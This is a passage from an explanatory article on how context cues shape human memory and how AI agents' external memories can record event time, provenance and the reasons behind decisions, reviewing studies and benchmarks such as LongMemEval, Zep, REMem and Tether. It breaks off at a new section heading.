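Psychologists often measure an effect by *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. In a 2001 meta-analysis, Steven Smith and Edward Vela combined 93 published effects of surroundings on memory and found an average *d* of 0.28. *Context reinstatement effects in younger and older adults' memory* (2026) combined 106 effects of various kinds of context, from 2,177 people, and found an average of 0.32, with no difference between younger and older adults. If *d* is 0.3, an average person tested in the surroundings where they learned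 scores higher than about 62% of people tested elsewhere, compared with 50% if surroundings made no difference. A study of 16 divers could easily miss an effect of that size.

Classroom results are weaker still. *Effects of similarity on environmental context cueing* (Smith, Handy and colleagues, 2013) describes a 1940 study in which students took exams in their usual room or another one, with their usual supervisor or a new one. They did best when both were familiar and worst when both were new, but the differences were not statistically significant. Several other studies found no drop in exam scores when students moved to a different room.

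One reason is that someone who links the words on a list into a story attends to the words and stores little about the room, so the room can't do much to help them recall the words later. Smith and Vela call this *overshadowing*.

The room also matters less when a person has better cues during the test, an effect Smith and Vela call *outshining*. An exam question about photosynthesis is a better cue than the colour of the walls. Recognition tests show people the word itself, which is the strongest possible cue. When Godden and Baddeley repeated their diving experiment in 1980 with a recognition test, they found no effect of place, according to Simply Psychology.

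Smith and colleagues designed an experiment to avoid these problems. They showed 99 students 30 words, each over a different five-second video of an everyday scene, such as a basketball game or a stairway. The students rated how well each word went with its scene and did not know a memory test would follow. While recalling the words, they saw ten of the original clips, ten new clips of scenes they had already seen, and ten clips of unfamiliar scenes.

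They recalled the most words when the original clip reappeared. A new clip of the same scene helped almost as much, and both were far better than no matching clip. In further experiments, a different scene of the same kind also helped, so a soccer match could bring back a word that had appeared over a baseball game. It helped less if the original scene had been given a specific label, such as "home run", that did not fit the new one. A contextual cue can therefore work without exactly matching the original surroundings, but how well it works depends partly on how the person understood those surroundings at the time, much as with "train" and "black".

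Results with these videos show that contextual cues can be powerful, but they are poor evidence of how much rooms affect memory in ordinary life, because the rating task made students connect each word with its scene. People rarely make such connections with the room they are in.

### Cues that many memories share

Each of those scenes was also paired with only one word. An earlier experiment with 324 students varied the number of words per scene, then replayed half the scenes during recall. With one word per scene, students recalled words more than six times as often if their scene was replayed. The ratio was about five to one with three words per scene, and not quite two to one with 15.

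The more memories a cue is attached to, the less it helps someone recall any one of them. Watkins and Watkins described this effect, called *cue overload*, in 1975. A psychology textbook from the University of Prince Edward Island illustrates it with a list of 99 words and one picture. "Picture" is an excellent cue for that one picture, but it would be a poor cue for any particular picture if the list had 25 of them.

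Cue overload may help explain why rooms and lakes are such weak cues. Being underwater is linked to all 36 words on a diver's list, so it can't single out any one of them. At best, it helps the diver separate that list from lists learned on land.

People usually recall more when a cue matches the memory better. *The myth of the encoding-retrieval match* (Nairne, 2002) argues that this happens because a better match normally adds details that distinguish the memory from others, not because of the match itself. On this view, increasing the match can improve recall, leave it unchanged or make it worse.

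Poirier, Nairne and colleagues (2012), in *Memory as Discrimination*, express this as a ratio. If *s*(*X*, *Eⱼ*) is how well cue *X* matches event *Eⱼ*, the chance of retrieving event *Eᵢ* is

*P*(*Eᵢ* | *X*) = *s*(*X*, *Eᵢ*) / Σⱼ *s*(*X*, *Eⱼ*)

The numerator is the match that encoding specificity requires. The denominator sums the matches of all competing events, including the right one, and so accounts for cue overload. The temporal context model uses a similar rule to select among words.

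Suppose the engineer from the library example carried out four upgrades in the spring, all in the same office, and only the one in March involved the faulty server. In June she tries to remember the March upgrade. Let each part of her cue add 1 to the match of every event it belongs to:

| Cue | Match to the March upgrade | Match to each of the other three | Chance of retrieving March |
|---|---|---|---|
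| Upgrade | 1 | 1 | 1/4 = 25% |
| Upgrade, office | 2 | 2 | 2/8 = 25% |
| Upgrade, server | 2 | 1 | 2/5 = 40% |
| Upgrade, server, office | 3 | 2 | 3/9 = 33% |
| Server | 1 | 0 | 1/1 = 100% |

Thinking of the office doubles the match to the March upgrade but doesn't improve her chances, because it doubles the match to the others as well. Thinking of the server instead raises her chances to 40%. If she then adds the office, the match to the March upgrade is stronger than with either cue alone, but her chances fall to 33%, so she would do best to think only of the server.

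The drop from 40% to 33% depends on adding the matches together, but some models multiply them. Suppose an event's match starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.2 for each part of the cue that doesn't belong to the event. "Upgrade" and "server" together then give 1 / (1 + 3 × 0.2), or about 63%, and adding the office doesn't change this. Under both rules, a cue that belongs equally to every competing event doesn't help.

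Poirier and colleagues tested whether a shared cue hinders memory. Students learned four nonsense syllables, each with three coloured shapes. Two of the shapes belonged only to that syllable, and the third was shared with another syllable. The students then saw some of the shapes and chose the right syllable as quickly as they could. The 24 students who had learned the pairings well enough took an average of 1.59 seconds with one unique shape and 1.62 seconds with two. With one unique shape and one shared shape they took 1.91 seconds, even though this display resembled what they had studied more closely than a single shape did.

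In another experiment, each animal had only two fruits as cues, so showing both repeated everything the student had seen beside the animal. Students still took longer when one of the fruits was shared (1.21 seconds) than when they saw a unique fruit alone (0.99 seconds).

These students had learned the material thoroughly and almost always answered correctly, so the shared cue slowed their answers by a fraction of a second without making them forget. The results support the direction of Nairne's claim, but they give little evidence of how often an extra cue makes people forget something in everyday life.

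Students found it much harder to choose the right word when they had to combine two cues. They learned four words, each with a particular bed, bookcase and sofa. Each bookcase went with one word. Each bed and each sofa went with two words, but each combination of bed and sofa went with only one. This resembles recalling what Anna said in Rome when Anna also attended other meetings and Rome also hosted others. Given the bed and sofa, students chose the right word 84% of the time and took 2.52 seconds. Given the bookcase, they were right 98% of the time and took 1.44 seconds.

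People can evidently combine two shared cues to find one memory, but it takes effort. If matches added up, the right word would have a match of 2 and two other words would have a match of 1 each, so the students would succeed only 50% of the time. They did much better, which suggests they combined the cues in a way closer to multiplication or worked out the answer by elimination.

### Going back in the mind

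People can also think back to a place without going there. This *mental reinstatement* is another reason why experiments with rooms often find little effect. Someone who takes a memory test in a new room may picture the old one without being asked, which removes the disadvantage the experimenter meant to create. In 1979 Steven Smith showed that picturing the old room becomes harder after a person has learned things in many different rooms. The video experiments with 30 different scenes used this difficulty.

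In *The relative value of environmental context reinstatement in free recall*, Fernández and Alonso (2001) asked some people to picture the room where they had studied a list. Both this instruction and returning to the actual room helped older adults but not younger ones. Younger adults may have pictured the room without being asked, or had better cues of their own. The 2026 meta-analysis found no general difference between the age groups, so this contrast may be specific to the experiment.

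Police interviewers use mental reinstatement in the *cognitive interview*, which the psychologists Edward Geiselman and Ronald Fisher developed in the 1980s. The interviewer asks a witness to picture the scene and to think about what they saw, heard and felt at the time. The witness then reports everything that comes to mind, however trivial, and may go through the events again in a different order. Witnesses generally give more correct details than in an ordinary interview, along with a smaller number of additional errors. Because the interview combines several techniques, these effects can't be attributed to mental reinstatement alone.

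Familiar surroundings can mislead people in recognition tests. Smith and colleagues describe a 2008 experiment by Hockley in which people studied words shown on pictures of places such as buildings and public gardens. People were more likely to say they had studied a word when it appeared on its original picture or a similar one. But they also said this more often about new words shown on familiar pictures, so they were no better at telling old words from new. A witness who returns to the scene of a crime might likewise find a suspect's face more familiar there, whether or not the witness had seen it before.

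The ratio rule also suggests that some details of a scene are better cues than others. A shop assistant who witnesses a robbery at her till has stood there on hundreds of other days, so picturing the till may not help her remember the robbery much. She would probably do better to start with something specific to that day, such as a broken heater or a late delivery.

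## What an agent writes down about an event, its time and its source

A broken heater can remind the shop assistant of the robbery only because her brain stored the two together. An agent's external memory contains only what the agent or the software around it wrote there, so the format of a *memory record* (one stored entry) limits which circumstances can serve as cues.

### One message in four formats

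Suppose Priya, the developer in the library example, also lets the agent manage her calendar. On 8 January she tells it that she likes her meetings in the afternoon. On Thursday, 12 March, she writes: "Since Monday last week I've wanted my meetings in the morning, because I now pick up my son at two." The agent could store this message in at least four formats:

| Format | What the agent stores | What it loses |
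|---|---|---|
| Raw log line | The message word for word, with "12 March, 09:14, session 41, Priya" | Nothing, as long as the date stays attached to "Monday last week" |
| Extracted fact | "Priya wants meetings in the morning" | The dates, the speaker, the reason, and any sign that this is a change |
| Fact with context fields | The same fact, plus "speaker: Priya; session: 41; true since: 2 March; stored: 12 March" | The reason, unless the format has a field for it |
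| Graph | One link from Priya to "morning meetings", with dates, and another from Priya to her son | The "because" that joined the two |

The raw line is complete but hard to find among thousands of others. The extracted fact is easy to find and is enough to schedule next week's meetings. But like "use version 2", it leaves out the reason, so nothing in it will prompt the agent to ask Priya again when the school closes for the summer.

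Context fields bind the fact to its date and its speaker, but they cover only the kinds of context that the designer thought of. A *knowledge graph* represents people and things as nodes and the relations between them as links, called edges. This makes it easy to collect everything about Priya. But an ordinary edge joins two things, so it can't record that one fact is the reason for another. The school run and the morning meetings end up as separate edges, without the "because" that connects them. The same would happen to the failed test and the return to version 2.

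### Two tests of long-term memory

Researchers often compare such formats on two sets of questions about long conversations, LongMemEval and LoCoMo.

*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) contains 500 questions, each with its own history of chats between a user and an assistant. In the smaller standard version, LongMemEval-S, a history has about 50 sessions and 115,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Language models wrote the sessions that contain the answers by playing both user and assistant, and people then edited them. The simulated user mentions the important facts in passing, for example by asking about car insurance instead of announcing a new car. The researchers hid these sessions among unrelated ones and gave every session a date.

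Some questions are about a single session and cover something the user or the assistant said, or a preference the assistant should take into account. Others require the agent to combine information from several sessions, notice that a fact has changed, or work out dates and the order of events. Thirty questions have no answer in the history, so the agent should say it doesn't know.

LoCoMo, which Adyasha Maharana and colleagues published in 2024, contains conversations between two invented people. Language models generated them from character descriptions and a timeline of events, and people checked the results, as *RL-Guided Temporal Localization for Dual-Channel Retrieval in Long-Horizon Agent Memory* (2026) explains. The full set has 50 conversations, but many researchers use a version with 10. *AMA* (2026) gives an average of 27 sessions and 16,600 tokens per conversation in this version,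 and counts 1,540 answerable questions:

- 841 need one piece of information
- 282 need several pieces
- 321 are about time
- 96 also need general knowledge

Another 446 questions have no answer, and many papers leave them out. A whole LoCoMo conversation fits easily into a current model's context window, so the test is less demanding than the number of sessions suggests.

Wu and colleagues compared storage formats on the larger version of LongMemEval, which has 500 sessions per history. Replacing the original text with summaries or extracted facts generally lowered accuracy because details were lost. However, extracted facts helped with questions that combined several sessions, perhaps because short, uniform statements are easier to compare.

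The best arrangement kept the original text and added the extracted facts only to the text used for search. With ten retrieved exchanges, OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o then answered 72.0% of the questions correctly, up from 67.0% without the added facts. Extracted facts seem to be more useful for finding the original conversation than for replacing it.

The same researchers tried 97 of the questions on ChatGPT in August 2024, with short histories of three to six sessions. ChatGPT stored facts about the user as the chat went on. It scored 57.7% with GPT-4o, while GPT-4o scored 91.8% when it could read the whole history. ChatGPT scored lower partly because it tended to overwrite important information with later information.

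### Two dates for every fact

An agent that overwrites "afternoon" with "morning" will schedule Priya's April meetings correctly, but it can no longer explain what it did earlier. Suppose that on 5 March it booked her a meeting for 3 p.m. that day, which she missed because she was at the school. She later asks why it ignored her wishes.

To answer, the agent needs two dates. *Event time* is when something happened or became true, and *record time* is when the agent learned of it or stored it. Priya's preference changed on 2 March, but the agent didn't learn of it until 12 March.

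Databases can keep both dates, an arrangement known as *bi-temporal*. Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues (2025), in *Zep*, applied it to agent memory. Zep is a commercial memory service, and Graphiti is the open-source software that builds its knowledge graph. A message goes through these steps:

1. Zep stores the message unchanged, with its sender and the time, as an "episode".
2. A language model reads the message along with the four before it and lists the people and things it mentions, always including the speaker.
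3. The model extracts facts, each as an edge between two of these people or things, and merges duplicates of facts already in the graph.
4. It uses the date of the message to work out that "Monday last week" was 2 March.
5. It compares the new facts with related old ones. If two facts contradict each other and their periods overlap, Zep ends the old one on the date the new one began.

Each edge has four timestamps. After the message of 12 March, Priya's two preferences look like this:

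| Fact | Became true (*t*_valid) | Stopped being true (*t*_invalid) | Stored (*t*_created) | Marked as outdated (*t*_expired) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afternoon meetings | 8 January | 2 March | 8 January | 12 March |
| Morning meetings | 2 March | – | 12 March | – |

A fact was true at time *t* if

*t*_valid ≤ *t* < *t*_invalid

and the memory treated it as current at time *t* if

*t*_created ≤ *t* < *t*_expired

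where a missing end date counts as later than any *t*. For 5 March, the test for what was true picks out "morning", and the test for what the memory treated as current picks out "afternoon". The agent can now tell Priya that it followed the only preference it had at the time.

If the agent had overwritten the old preference, the 3 p.m. booking would look like a mistake. If it had kept both preferences but only the time it recorded each one, the change would seem to have happened on 12 March, and the agent would have no reason to check its other bookings since 2 March.

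Zep can pass both the old and new preferences to the language model with their date ranges, and the model has to infer from these that "afternoon" ended on 2 March. The search methods that Rasmussen and colleagues describe look for matching words, similar meanings and nearby nodes in the graph, not for matching dates. *Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026) criticises Zep for ignoring time during search.

On LongMemEval-S, GPT-4o scored 71.2% with Zep and 60.2% when given the whole history. Rasmussen and colleagues report this as an 18.5% improvement relative to the lower score. On questions about dates and order, Zep raised accuracy from 45.1% to 62.4%. It also reduced the text the model had to read from 115,000 tokens to 1,600.

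These gains are weaker evidence for the four timestamps than they look. Questions about changed facts test the timestamps most directly, and on those GPT-4o improved only from 78.2% to 83.3%, while the smaller GPT-4o mini fell from 76.9% to 74.4%. Rasmussen and colleagues suspect that less capable models have trouble understanding the dates. On questions about what the assistant had said in a single session, GPT-4o fell from 94.6% to 80.4%, as one would expect if extraction drops details. A better test would remove only the timestamps from the same graph.

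Mem0, another memory system, can delete a fact when a new one contradicts it, but its graph version only marks the old fact as invalid, according to *GASim* (2026).

When two facts contradict each other, Zep always favours the newer information. Suppose Priya's colleague Tom, who last planned a meeting with her in January, writes in April that "Priya likes afternoon meetings." Zep is instructed to use a message's date as the starting date for a present-tense statement. It would therefore record Tom's claim as a new preference that began in April, and would mark the preference Priya had stated herself as ended.

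### Where a record came from

"Where" usually means a place for a person, but for an agent it can mean the session in which the agent learned something, the person who told it, or the file, tool or website it used. If the agent runs a robot or a phone, "where" can also mean a physical position.

The place where an event happened is separate from the source of its record, which is called the record's *provenance*. Event time and record time are separate in much the same way. In March the upgrade failed on a particular server, and the agent learned this from the output of a test. If Priya had told the agent instead, the server would be the same, but the provenance of the record would be Priya.

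An agent that helps people find their own files may also need to know where those people were. Mason (2025), in *Indaleko*, points out that people remember "the presentation before my Chicago trip" rather than the file's name. His prototype search system, which indexed 31 million files, is built around five kinds of context: time, place, other people, the task, and the surroundings. "Where" means the user's location when they made or used the file, not the folder that holds it, which the user has often forgotten.

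A memory's source matters most when an agent stores something it was told as if it had seen it. Suppose Tom tells the agent in May that the failed test now passes on version 3, and the agent saves "the test passes on version 3". In June it finds this line and upgrades the library. The line would be good grounds for upgrading if the agent had run the test itself, but Tom may have run it on a different server or repeated what someone else told him. The agent should have stored "Tom said on 6 May that the test passes on version 3", which remains true even if Tom was wrong.

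The mistake can also get worse if the agent copies Tom's claim into the project's documentation, later reads that page and stores the claim again. It then has two records that seem to confirm each other, one from an apparently official document, although both come from a single remark by Tom.

Zep keeps much of the information needed to prevent this. It links every fact to the message it came from and always includes the speaker in the graph. Its current documentation still describes these sources as part of the graph. But the 2025 design has no field for whether the agent observed something or was told it, and a link to the source helps only if the agent follows it before acting. Rasmussen and colleagues did not test these links in their experiments.

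### Facts paired with a written scene

Stern and Nadel (2026), in *Drawing on Memory*, took a different approach from adding fields. People remember a word better if they draw it than if they write it, possibly because drawing forces them to commit to specific details. A text-only agent can describe a scene instead of drawing it.

In their method, *dual-trace encoding*, the agent stores two linked entries for each piece of personal information. The "fact trace" lists the details with a category, a confidence level and a timestamp. The "scene trace" begins with "Picture:" and works the same details into a concrete image. In one example, a user has raised $200 at a church bake sale and finished a 5-kilometre charity run in 35 minutes. The scene shows a corkboard with a race bib that reads "Finished: 35:00", next to a church bulletin with "$200 raised" circled. Every scene ends with the warning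 "Mnemonic depiction only. Not evidence."

The agent first decides whether to store a session. It awards up to two points each for how personal, specific and explicit the information is, and stores any session with at least three points. When asked a question, the agent searches for matching entries. If it finds a fact and a scene, it reconstructs the scene before answering. If it finds only a fact, it answers with less confidence, and if it finds nothing, it says so.

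Stern and Nadel compared this agent with one that used the same scoring and the same format for facts but wrote no scenes. Both used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and both answered questions from LongMemEval-S:

| Type of question | Facts and scenes | Facts only | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single session | 75% | 75% | 0 (−15 to +15) |
| Several sessions | 50% | 20% | +30 (+10 to +50) |
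| Changed facts | 80% | 55% | +25 (+10 to +45) |
| Dates and order | 65% | 25% | +40 (+15 to +65) |
| No answer available | 100% | 95% | +5 (0 to +16) |
| All 99 questions | 73.7% | 53.5% | +20.2 (+12 to +29) |

The agent with scenes correctly answered 22 questions that the agent without scenes missed, while the reverse was true for only 2 questions. A difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The agent wrote more than twice as much text with scenes, but it read far more than it wrote, and its total token use was slightly lower with scenes, both when storing memories and when answering questions.

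The results for each question type are much less certain, because each rests on about 20 questions. On questions about dates and order, the two agents answered 13 and 5 correctly. For single sessions, the data are compatible with a moderate gain, a moderate loss or no effect. The intervals cover variation between questions, but not how the results might change if the agents stored everything again from the beginning.

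It is also unclear what the scenes contributed. Stern and Nadel suggest that writing a scene, like drawing, produces a richer memory, but they acknowledge that they did not separate this effect from that of reading the scene later. Drawing a word may strengthen a person's memory of it even if the drawing is thrown away. An agent that deletes its scene keeps only the fact, so the scene could have helped only by leading the agent to write a better fact. Hiding the scenes when the agent answers would show how much they help by improving the facts.

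Another useful comparison would give the second agent plainer extra text, such as a sentence about when the event happened and what came before it. Results improved most on questions about dates and order, and such a sentence might have helped just as much.

The scenes also contain invented details, so they are not records of context in the ordinary sense. The corkboard, for example, exists only in the image. The real circumstances were a bake sale, a race, and a later chat in which the user mentioned them. Invented details may be harmless if they only help distinguish an entry from others, but the agent may also reason from them. In one case, Stern and Nadel's agent first named the wrong one of two hobby projects as the earlier. It corrected itself after reading a date in the scene and a description of the other project as "already on a shelf nearby, partially assembled from a few weeks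 before". The corrected answer was right, but the agent had treated a scene as evidence despite the warning.

Stern and Nadel's description of LongMemEval-S does not match the original description by Wu and colleagues. Stern and Nadel call it the single-user version of the benchmark and say its sessions are real conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection of chats. According to Wu and colleagues, the "S" version is the smaller one, language models wrote the sessions that contain the answers, and only some of the unrelated sessions came from ShareGPT.

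A more important difference is that Stern and Nadel seem to have put the histories of 100 questions into one memory. They used 4,575 sessions for 100 questions, or about 46 per question, which is close to the size of one history in the original. If they did combine the histories, the agent stored the cars, jobs and hobbies of many invented people as if they all belonged to one person. Plain facts would be unusually easy to confuse in such a memory, and a scene that ties several details together might help more than it would with one real user.

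Two smaller problems add to the doubt. The agent with scenes processed 200 fewer sessions than the other one. According to the paper, about 78% of sessions contain nothing personal worth storing, yet both agents stored something from more than half of the sessions they processed.

Stern and Nadel also designed a version for coding agents, in which the scene describes a real moment in the work, with file names, error messages, and what came before and after. This would suit the library decision much better than a corkboard. They have so far tried it only in four manual tests. In one, the agent ignored the instruction to use the new format and wrote to its usual memory until they put the whole procedure into its main instructions.

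### Summaries of whole events

A simpler way to keep the parts of an event together is to put them in one sentence. *REMem* (Shu, Jonnalagedda and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory that stores each event as a "gist", a short summary with a date. The summary also includes the participants, places and intentions, and replaces phrases such as "last week" with calendar dates. From Priya's message it might produce "12 March 2026: Priya has wanted morning meetings since 2 March because she picks up her son at two." A sentence like this can include the reason for her preference as well as the dates.

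REMem also extracts facts in three parts (subject, relation and object), with a start date, an end date or a single date where possible. A graph links the facts to the summaries. When a new fact contradicts an old one, REMem keeps both, whereas Zep ends the old one. This protects Priya's own statement from Tom's outdated claim, but the agent has to work out from the dates which fact applies at retrieval.

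Shu and colleagues tested two versions. One searches the memory once. The other lets the agent search several times, follow links in the graph and filter by date. They used two sets of conversations, LoCoMo and RealTalk, which contains chats between real people, and two sets of questions about the order and duration of events, Complex-TR and Test of Time. All the systems used GPT-4.1 mini. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

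| System | LoCoMo | RealTalk | Complex-TR | Test of Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REMem, one search | 77.5 | 65.3 | 82.6 | 72.5 |
| REMem, several searches | 76.2 | 63.7 | 89.6 | 93.1 |
| Similarity search over the original text | 73.0 | 59.5 | 80.4 | 68.9 |
| Graphiti | 52.5 | 35.3 | 78.8 | – |
| Model reads everything | 76.7 | 65.1 | 81.6 | 79.7 |

For the conversations, one search through REMem worked about as well as reading everything. On LoCoMo, it used about 900 tokens per question, compared with 26,000 for reading everything. REMem did modestly better than plain similarity search. LoCoMo may not be hard enough to show a bigger difference, since only 14.2% of its questions draw on more than one session.

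The advantage was larger for questions about order and duration, where the agent needed several searches. On Complex-TR, however, much of this gain did not require a new memory format. The score for similarity search rose from 80.4% to 88.3% when Shu and colleagues added an existing prompt that tells the model to reason along a timeline. The prompt made no difference on Test of Time.

Graphiti's low scores are hard to reconcile with the results Rasmussen and colleagues reported for Zep. Shu and colleagues used the open-source software instead of the commercial service, with a different model and different questions, and they were testing a competitor to their own system. They attribute the low scores to Graphiti's graph being built around people and things, which in their view splits up events.

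Tests of their own system, REMem, give some support to this explanation. When they removed the summaries and left only the facts, its score on LoCoMo fell from 76.2% to 48.9%. When they removed the facts instead, it fell only to 74.1%. This shows that three-part facts are a poor substitute for a description of the event, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of keeping an event together, because a summary also contains more text than a three-part fact.

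Storing a date did not guarantee that the agent used it correctly. Of 100 wrong answers on LoCoMo, 19 involved errors with dates or numbers. In one, the correct answer was the weekend after 3 June, but the agent answered 18–19 June. Of 100 wrong answers on Complex-TR, 42 had the right people or organisations but the wrong period.

REMem's summaries work best when an event's context appears near the event in the text, but in stories and reports it may be several paragraphs away. Rajesh, Holur and colleagues built the Generative Semantic Workspace to deal with this problem (*Beyond Fact Retrieval*, AAAI 2026).

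In their example, an unnamed man enters the Metropolitan Museum of Art, and a clock reminds him that it is September 22, 2026. Later in the chapter, he hears Carter Stewart give a talk on statistics. No sentence states where and when Stewart spoke, so a reader has to infer that he was in the same place on the same day as the man listening to him.

The system makes this inference while it stores the text. One component, the Operator, reads a short passage and lists the people in it, their roles and current states, what they do, and any times and places. It also lists questions the passage leaves open, such as when an arrested man will go on trial. A second component, the Reconciler, merges this output into a running record of the whole text and assigns the same time and place to people in the same scene. For Stewart, the record contains his role as a presenter, his topic, the museum and the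 date. To answer a question, the system finds the names in the question, writes a short summary about each matching person, and passes the most relevant summaries to a language model.

Rajesh and colleagues tested the workspace on EpBench, a set of questions about an artificial book of 200 chapters in which the same people, places and dates keep recurring. They measured F1, which combines the share of a system's answers that are correct with the share of all correct answers that it finds. A perfect score is 1. The workspace scored 0.850, similarity search scored 0.771, and GPT-4o reading the whole book scored 0.629. The workspace used about 3,600 tokens per question, compared with about 8,800 for similarity search.

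The workspace's advantage depended on how many events a question covered. For questions about one event, the workspace scored 0.744 and similarity search 0.726. For questions about six or more, the workspace found 82% of the correct answers, and the next best system found 68%. This would be expected if the workspace's main strength is keeping similar events apart and collecting all those that match. In a version of the book with 2,000 chapters, the workspace still scored higher, 0.773 to 0.675.

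*CAST* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) groups messages into scenes when at least two of time, place and topic match, then files the scenes under the people involved. The paper reports average gains of about 8% in F1 over other systems on LoCoMo and EpBench. *ARTEM* (Tan, Subagdja and Tan) stores time, place, people and content in separate channels. It scored 0.585 on putting EpBench's events in order, compared with 0.290 for the best language model that read the book directly, but the evaluation left out 52 of the 600 questions, mostly harder ones.

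EpBench suits all three designs unusually well because it generates each chapter from a template with a date, a place, a person and an event, which are close to the categories these systems extract. The templates have no separate field for why the event happened.

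## Recording the reasons for an agent's decisions

A designer who wants an agent's memory to hold the "why" of a decision has to choose what to put there. When the agent went back to version 2 of the library in March, it could have stored any of these:

- The *premises* of its conclusion. Version 3 fails a certain test on a certain server, and the service has to run on that server.
- Its *goal* and the *rejected options*. It wanted the service running again by evening, and it considered moving the service to another server but decided that this would take too long.
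- Its *written reasoning*, the text the model produced while it worked out what to do.

These roughly match the causes, goals and justifications that people give for their own actions, but software can separate them more cleanly than people do. An agent can use the premises to check whether a conclusion still holds, and the rejected options to see what else it could do if it doesn't. The written reasoning may contain all of this, but it is long and may not describe how the model reached its decision.

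### Premises and truth maintenance

Programs kept track of premises long before language models existed. In 1979 Jon Doyle described a *truth maintenance system*, which stored a *justification* for each conclusion that a problem-solving program drew. The justification recorded the premises behind the conclusion. The system marked each statement "in" (believed) or "out" (not believed). When it changed a premise to "out", it did the same to every conclusion that relied on that premise and had no other justification.

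Suppose the agent had stored its March decision in this form:

- F: version 3 fails the test on the old server
- S: the service runs on the old server
- K: keep version 2 (justified by F and S together)

In May the company retires the server, so S goes out. K then goes out too, although nobody has mentioned the library. A belief that is out may still be true, so version 2 may still be the better choice. But the agent no longer has a recorded reason to think so, and it should check again before it turns down the developer's request.

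The outcome would be different if K had a second justification, such as L, a licensing problem with version 3. De Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-based TMS*, made such alternatives explicit by labelling each statement with all the sets of assumptions that support it. The label of K would be

label(K) = { {F, S}, {L} }

and K holds whenever the current assumptions include every member of at least one of these sets. In June the current assumptions are F and L. They include all of {L}, so K still holds. Without the licensing problem only F would remain, and K would not hold. Because the test is so simple, the program can compare several sets of assumptions at once, while earlier systems had to keep one consistent set of beliefs at a time.

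De Kleer's program also stores *nogoods*, which are sets of assumptions that contradict each other. If the test has to pass, then "version 3" and "old server" form a nogood. It rules out every plan that combines the two but still allows version 3 on other servers. The note "use version 2" rules out version 3 on those servers too, which the failed test did not.

The programs that used these systems gave them justifications in a strict logical form. An agent has to find its premises in chat messages, build logs and test output, and often nobody tells it when a premise no longer holds.

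### A true record that leads to a wrong decision

In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) adapted truth maintenance to agents that publish objects such as software packages. Such an agent should verify an object before publishing it. Verification can be slow or expensive, so it helps to remember which objects have already passed.

In one simulated history, a library called grouse v2 uses a model called aspen v3, which carries a signature made with a key called onyx v4. In session 1 the agent checks all three, and they pass. In session 23 the user mentions a security advisory that revokes the key. In session 29 the user asks the agent to publish grouse v2. A search for grouse finds the accurate record that it passed in session 1, but nothing about onyx, so the agent publishes a library that would now fail the check.

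The rule behind the example is that a version passes only if nothing is wrong with it and all its parents pass, where the parents are the versions it directly rests on. For version *v* with parents *u*₁ to *uₙ*, at time *t*,

passₜ(*v*) = ownₜ(*v*) ∧ passₜ(*u*₁) ∧ … ∧ passₜ(*uₙ*)

The symbol ∧ means "and", and ownₜ(*v*) is true as long as *v* has no fault of its own. For grouse, the rule is own(grouse) ∧ own(aspen) ∧ own(onyx). Revoking the key makes the last term false, which makes the whole expression false.

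A more capable model might still make this mistake. Two memory stores could differ only in whether they contain the advisory about onyx. If the search for grouse returns the same records from both, the agent has no basis for deciding differently in the two cases, even though publishing would be right in one and wrong in the other. The agent can be sure only if it repeats the check, which the memory was supposed to make unnecessary.

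Wang and colleagues built a memory called Tether, which adds *derivation links*, stored pointers from a conclusion to the premises on which it rests:

1. When the agent records that grouse v2 passed, a language model also writes down which exact versions the verdict depends on. This is easy at that moment, because the user has just pasted a file that lists them.
2. When the user reports that the key is no longer valid, the model marks the key's own record as failed. It does not have to find everything that depends on the key.
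3. When the agent next consults its memory, Tether follows the links through the whole store. If a passing verdict depends, at any distance, on something that has failed or that has a newer version on record, the agent sees "null" in place of "true".
4. The agent checks the objects marked "null" and relies on memory for the others.

"Null" means "not settled", much like "out" in Doyle's system. Tether leaves the stored verdict unchanged and, at every reading, recomputes which verdicts to withdraw.

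### What happened on Fallout

To test Tether, Wang and colleagues wrote a program called Fallout that generates long histories in which each failure is revealed at least five sessions after the verdicts it undermines. The main set has 720 requests involving 2,903 objects in software, research and manufacturing. A language model played the user and was given no information about the experiment's purpose. Every memory system received the same conversations. One of these systems, a plain fact memory, was Tether without the links. All the agents used OpenAI's gpt-6-luna and were instructed to reuse what was already established in memory.

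| Memory | Failed objects published | Objects published despite a failure upstream | Checks per object |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the agent checks everything) | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Facts only | 1.2% | 61.9% | 0.27 |
| Mem0 | 16.7% | 42.2% | 0.50 |
| A-Mem | 0.8% | 8.9% | 0.86 |
| Graphiti | 6.7% | 8.7% | 0.83 |
| Tether | 2.2% | 0.3% | 0.63 |

Agents using the fact memory published 844 of the 1,364 objects with an upstream failure, while agents using Tether published 4. The Tether agents also made 37% fewer checks than agents that verified everything. Most of this reduction came from objects that no failure had affected, which they checked an average of 0.15 times each.

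The fact memory did badly even when the search found the relevant failure. When agents accepted or rejected an outdated verdict without a check, they published 645 of 657 objects if nothing about the failed ancestor was in view, and 199 of 318 if something was. Letting the models read the entire store when writing and using records reduced the share of upstream failures published from 62% to 25%. A bigger context window helps, but the model still has to put the chain together itself and often fails.

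Agents using A-Mem, which links notes with related meanings, and Graphiti, the software behind Zep, rechecked nearly everything, even before any failure had occurred, which makes both systems look fairly safe in the table. A-Mem showed the agent the failed ancestor's name for over 99% of the affected objects, so its remaining errors were not search failures. Graphiti ends an old fact when a new one contradicts it, but "onyx is revoked" does not contradict "grouse passed". It also stores facts as links between two things, while a revocation often mentions only one. For 56 of 240 revocations, it stored no fact about the failed object.

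Wang and colleagues also tested a cruder method, which withdrew every passing verdict as soon as anything failed. It protected agents against upstream failures as well as Tether did, but it required 32% more checks. In a real deployment, where failures keep occurring, this method would end up checking almost everything.

Wang and colleagues also tested leaving the verdicts in place and giving the agent the upstream records for each one, so that it could judge for itself. Agents then published 2.6% of the objects with a failure upstream, compared with 0.3% when Tether withdrew the verdicts, and read 55% more text. Both rates are low, but the comparison suggests that links are more dependable when a simple program follows them than when a language model has to reason about them. Permanently saving the withdrawn verdicts as "null" also raised the rate, to 2.0%, because the model that wrote later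 records treated those values as if someone had reported them and left more failed objects marked as passing.

### When the links are missing

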